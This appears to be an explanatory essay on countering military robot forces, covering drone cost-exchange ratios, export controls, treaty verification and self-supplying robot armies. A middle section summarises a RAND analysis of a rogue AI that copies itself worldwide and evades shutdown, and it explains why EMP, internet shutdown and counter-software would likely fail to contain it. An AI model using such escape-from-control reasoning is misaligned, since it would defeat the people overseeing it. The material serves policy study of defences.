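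Small attack drones are the main threat to ground robots. Ukrainian drones struck 511 Russian ground robots in August 2026, the most in any month up to then (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026, *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones*). By late November the count for the year had passed 4,000, but the General Staff's separate tally, which goes back to 2022, was only 3,213 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The larger figure may include robots that the Russians later repaired.

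Terrain helps the defenders too. Bidochko writes that a ground robot has to cross the craters, clay and undergrowth that a drone flies over, and that a vehicle built for towns may fail in dense woods. Mines can immobilise a ground robot, and extra armour adds weight, heat and cost. But in a NATO exercise in Latvia, ground robots gave one side an element of surprise over opponents who had only aerial drones, according to C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026).

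| Defence | Cost of one attempt | Works poorly against |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | A little electricity | Fibre-optic and self-guiding machines |
| Microwaves | About 10 pence, plus an expensive weapon | Distant or well-shielded machines |
| Heavy machine gun | Perhaps several hundred dollars of ammunition | High or fast drones |
| Small attack drone | Several hundred dollars | Robots under cover or behind jammers |
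| Interceptor drone | Up to about $3,000 | Jet-powered drones |
| NASAMS missile | About $1 million | Large numbers of cheap targets |
| Patriot missile | More than $3 million | Large numbers of cheap targets |

The missile prices come from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. Shooting down one jet drone can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, depending on the weapon, according to a Ukrainian charity cited in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000* (Mukhina, 2026).

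### When defenders lose the exchange

By a common estimate, a Shahed costs about $35,000, so a Patriot missile costs as much as 85 of them. A $3,000 interceptor that succeeds one time in three costs $9,000 per kill, about a quarter of the Shahed's price.

A kill that costs less than its target can still be too expensive for a poor country. Suppose the attacker spends its whole budget on robots and the defender has to destroy every one. The defender can afford this only if

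cost per kill / price of a robot ≤ defender's budget / attacker's budget

If the attacker has ten times as much money as the defender, the defender must spend no more than a tenth of a robot's price to destroy it. In the table's example, the attacker spends $3 billion and the defender $300 million.

| Robot | Price | Number the attacker can buy | What the defender can spend on each |
|---|---|---|---|
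| Phantom humanoid | $150,000 | 20,000 | $15,000 |
| Simple tracked vehicle | $20,000 | 150,000 | $2,000 |
| Cheapest four-legged robot | $1,600 | 1.9 million | $160 |

Suppose the defender uses $500 attack drones that destroy their target one time in five, so each kill costs an average of $2,500. The defender can then easily afford to stop the humanoids, can't quite afford to stop the tracked vehicles, and can't come close to affording enough drones to stop the four-legged robots. The $1,600 price for the four-legged robots comes from Denain and Rivière, who found that Chinese makers had undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. A robot at that price can't carry much, and the world makes far too few four-legged robots for anyone to field 1.9 million of them soon. But the example shows why many cheap, mediocre robots may be more dangerous than a few impressive ones.

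A defender with enough money can still run out of interceptors. DroneXL reported in March that Russia could make 404 Shaheds a day and wanted to reach 1,000 by the end of the year. If stopping each one took two interceptors on average, Ukraine would then need 2,000 a day, twice what its firms could make early in the year. The drones that get through may also destroy something worth far more than the attack cost. CSIS puts Russia's cost at roughly $350,000 for each target that a Shahed-type drone strikes, and a power transformer can be worth several million.

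### RAND's options against a rogue AI

Guns and jammers are of little use against an AI that has copied itself onto computers around the world. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three ways the United States might respond to such an AI at short notice and without help from other countries. In his scenario, the AI threatens people on a huge scale and can survive without human maintainers.

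The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, because each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse has a field of 50,000 volts per metre and induces 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold. One explosion produces a near-maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering an area the size of the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions.

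The pulses would probably wreck power grids and communications that people needed to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them and retaliate. Vermeer also warns that shielded robots might survive largely undamaged. If so, the pulses could leave people worse off, because they would disable the human side while the robots kept working.

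Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and the systems that run factories and power stations. Governments could interfere with the systems that route traffic or translate website names into numerical addresses, but a capable AI might find other routes or use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would be impossible in a reasonable time, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet. A shutdown might also have little effect on robots with their own radio network.

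The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the AI needed. Another would find the AI and delete it. This option would do the least damage if it worked, but the software might escape control, and restrictions meant to prevent that could make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI. The software would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power piece by piece. Vermeer thinks this approach is more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

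Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan together in advance and try to prevent the crisis. His conclusion doesn't apply directly to robots. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, because they have no global reach. He expects such measures to do less harm when the target is known, and a machine army's robots, chargers and depots all have physical locations.

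A government would still have to find out who was behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants playing the American president's senior advisers needed to identify the attacker before they could shape an international response. Robots that crossed a border might be obeying their owner, an intruder or their own control brain. A government that guessed wrong could retaliate against a country that had lost control of its army.

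### Limiting the army before it fights

It would be much safer to limit a machine army before it attacked anyone. Governments could restrict exports of chips, magnets or precision parts, or agree to cap the number of robots.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Governments could also track who owns such chips and require them to report their location. These controls can slow the training of better models for controlling robots. They would do less to stop an army from using models it already had, because a useful robot model can run on a fairly modest chip. An army of 100,000 robots might need only one such chip per robot, and a few lorries could carry them all.

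China has similar power over magnets. It makes around 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which give electric motors a lot of torque for their weight. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for some of them. Elon Musk said that month that the controls had affected Tesla's Optimus robot, and that China wanted assurances the magnets would not go to military uses. The following month a magnet shortage stopped work at a Ford car plant in Chicago for a week. Controls like these can therefore take effect quickly, but they can also hurt companies that have nothing to do with robots.

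But an owner who expects the controls can stockpile magnets. If a humanoid needs three kilograms of magnets, 100,000 humanoids need 300 tonnes, which would fit in about a dozen shipping containers. Motors can also use weaker magnets or none, but they would be heavier.

How well export controls on precision parts work depends on who makes the parts. Japanese companies long led the market for reducers, but Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers are disrupting it by accepting lower profits and investing heavily. Japanese export controls might delay a new producer elsewhere but would hardly stop China. Controls on the machine tools that cut gears for reducers could last longer, because those tools are harder to copy, but companies have evaded such rules before. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine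 propellers, and the sale did not become public until 1987.

### Counting robots that also have civilian jobs

Countries have agreed to limit conventional armies before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each, and also limited artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors visited bases to count weapons, and the members destroyed more than 50,000 of them. Relations between Russia and NATO later collapsed, and Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and formally left in 2023.

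That treaty was easier to check than a robot treaty would be, because tanks have no ordinary civilian use, while a warehouse humanoid may need only a software update to serve in an army. If the world makes five million humanoids a year, an army of 100,000 would be 2% of one year's output.

Suppose a country keeps a million humanoids in 1,000 warehouses and hides its military robots in ten of them. If inspectors visit 100 warehouses at random, they have about a 65% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. Those would be good odds if they were looking for tanks, but if the military robots look the same as all the others, the inspectors could walk past them without noticing.

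Inspectors could look for things that civilian robots don't need, such as weapon mounts, armoured charging vehicles, ammunition stores and military exercises. A treaty limiting these would be easier to enforce than one limiting robot bodies. But it would give less warning, because an owner with a large civilian fleet could break the limit as fast as it could arm its robots.

Governments could also limit or register all robots, whatever their jobs. Each robot could have a serial number and a yearly inspection, as cars do in many countries. This would make a large secret fleet harder to assemble, but a low limit would be very expensive for an economy that depended on robot workers. Counting factories might be simpler because satellites can see them, but a small factory might be enough to build an army. If it produced as many robots per square metre as UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, a factory that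 made 100,000 humanoids a year would cover only 0.14 square kilometres and look much like any other factory of that size.

### From thousands of robots to a self-supplying force

All these methods would work better against today's robot forces than against the one in the full scenario. The main difference is closure, the share of its needs that a force can meet by itself. The table compares a force like Ukraine's today, which has thousands of robots but relies on people and imports, with one that mines, builds and repairs for itself.

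| Method | Force of thousands today | Self-supplying force |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Can slow growth within months | No effect, except on parts the force still imports |
| Cutting radio links | Stops most robots, because people steer them | Delays orders, but the robots can act without them |
| Interrupting power at the front | Stops moving robots within hours | Still works, but machines can repair the damage day and night |
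| Destroying robots | Works if kills are cheap | Works only if losses exceed production |
| Destroying factories | Suppliers in other countries may replace them | Slows growth, but the sites are large and the force can defend them |
| Limits and inspection | Can cover weapons and military units | Probably too late, unless the owner still cooperates |

Some of these methods can still work against a robot army that makes some or all of its own supplies. An army that makes its own motors but imports its chips is still vulnerable to chip controls. One that makes everything it needs would no longer depend on other countries, but it would still need its factories and electricity to recharge.

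Growth is the bigger problem for defenders. A force of 10,000 robots that doubled every year would begin by adding about 19 a day. In August 2026 Ukraine was hitting 16 or 17 Russian ground robots a day, which would be nearly enough to stop such a force from growing if every hit destroyed a robot. A force of a million would begin by adding about 1,900 a day. Defenders would probably hit more robots than Ukraine did, because a larger force offers more targets. But they would need more than a hundred times Ukraine's rate to stop the force from growing, and the rate they needed would double with every year of delay.
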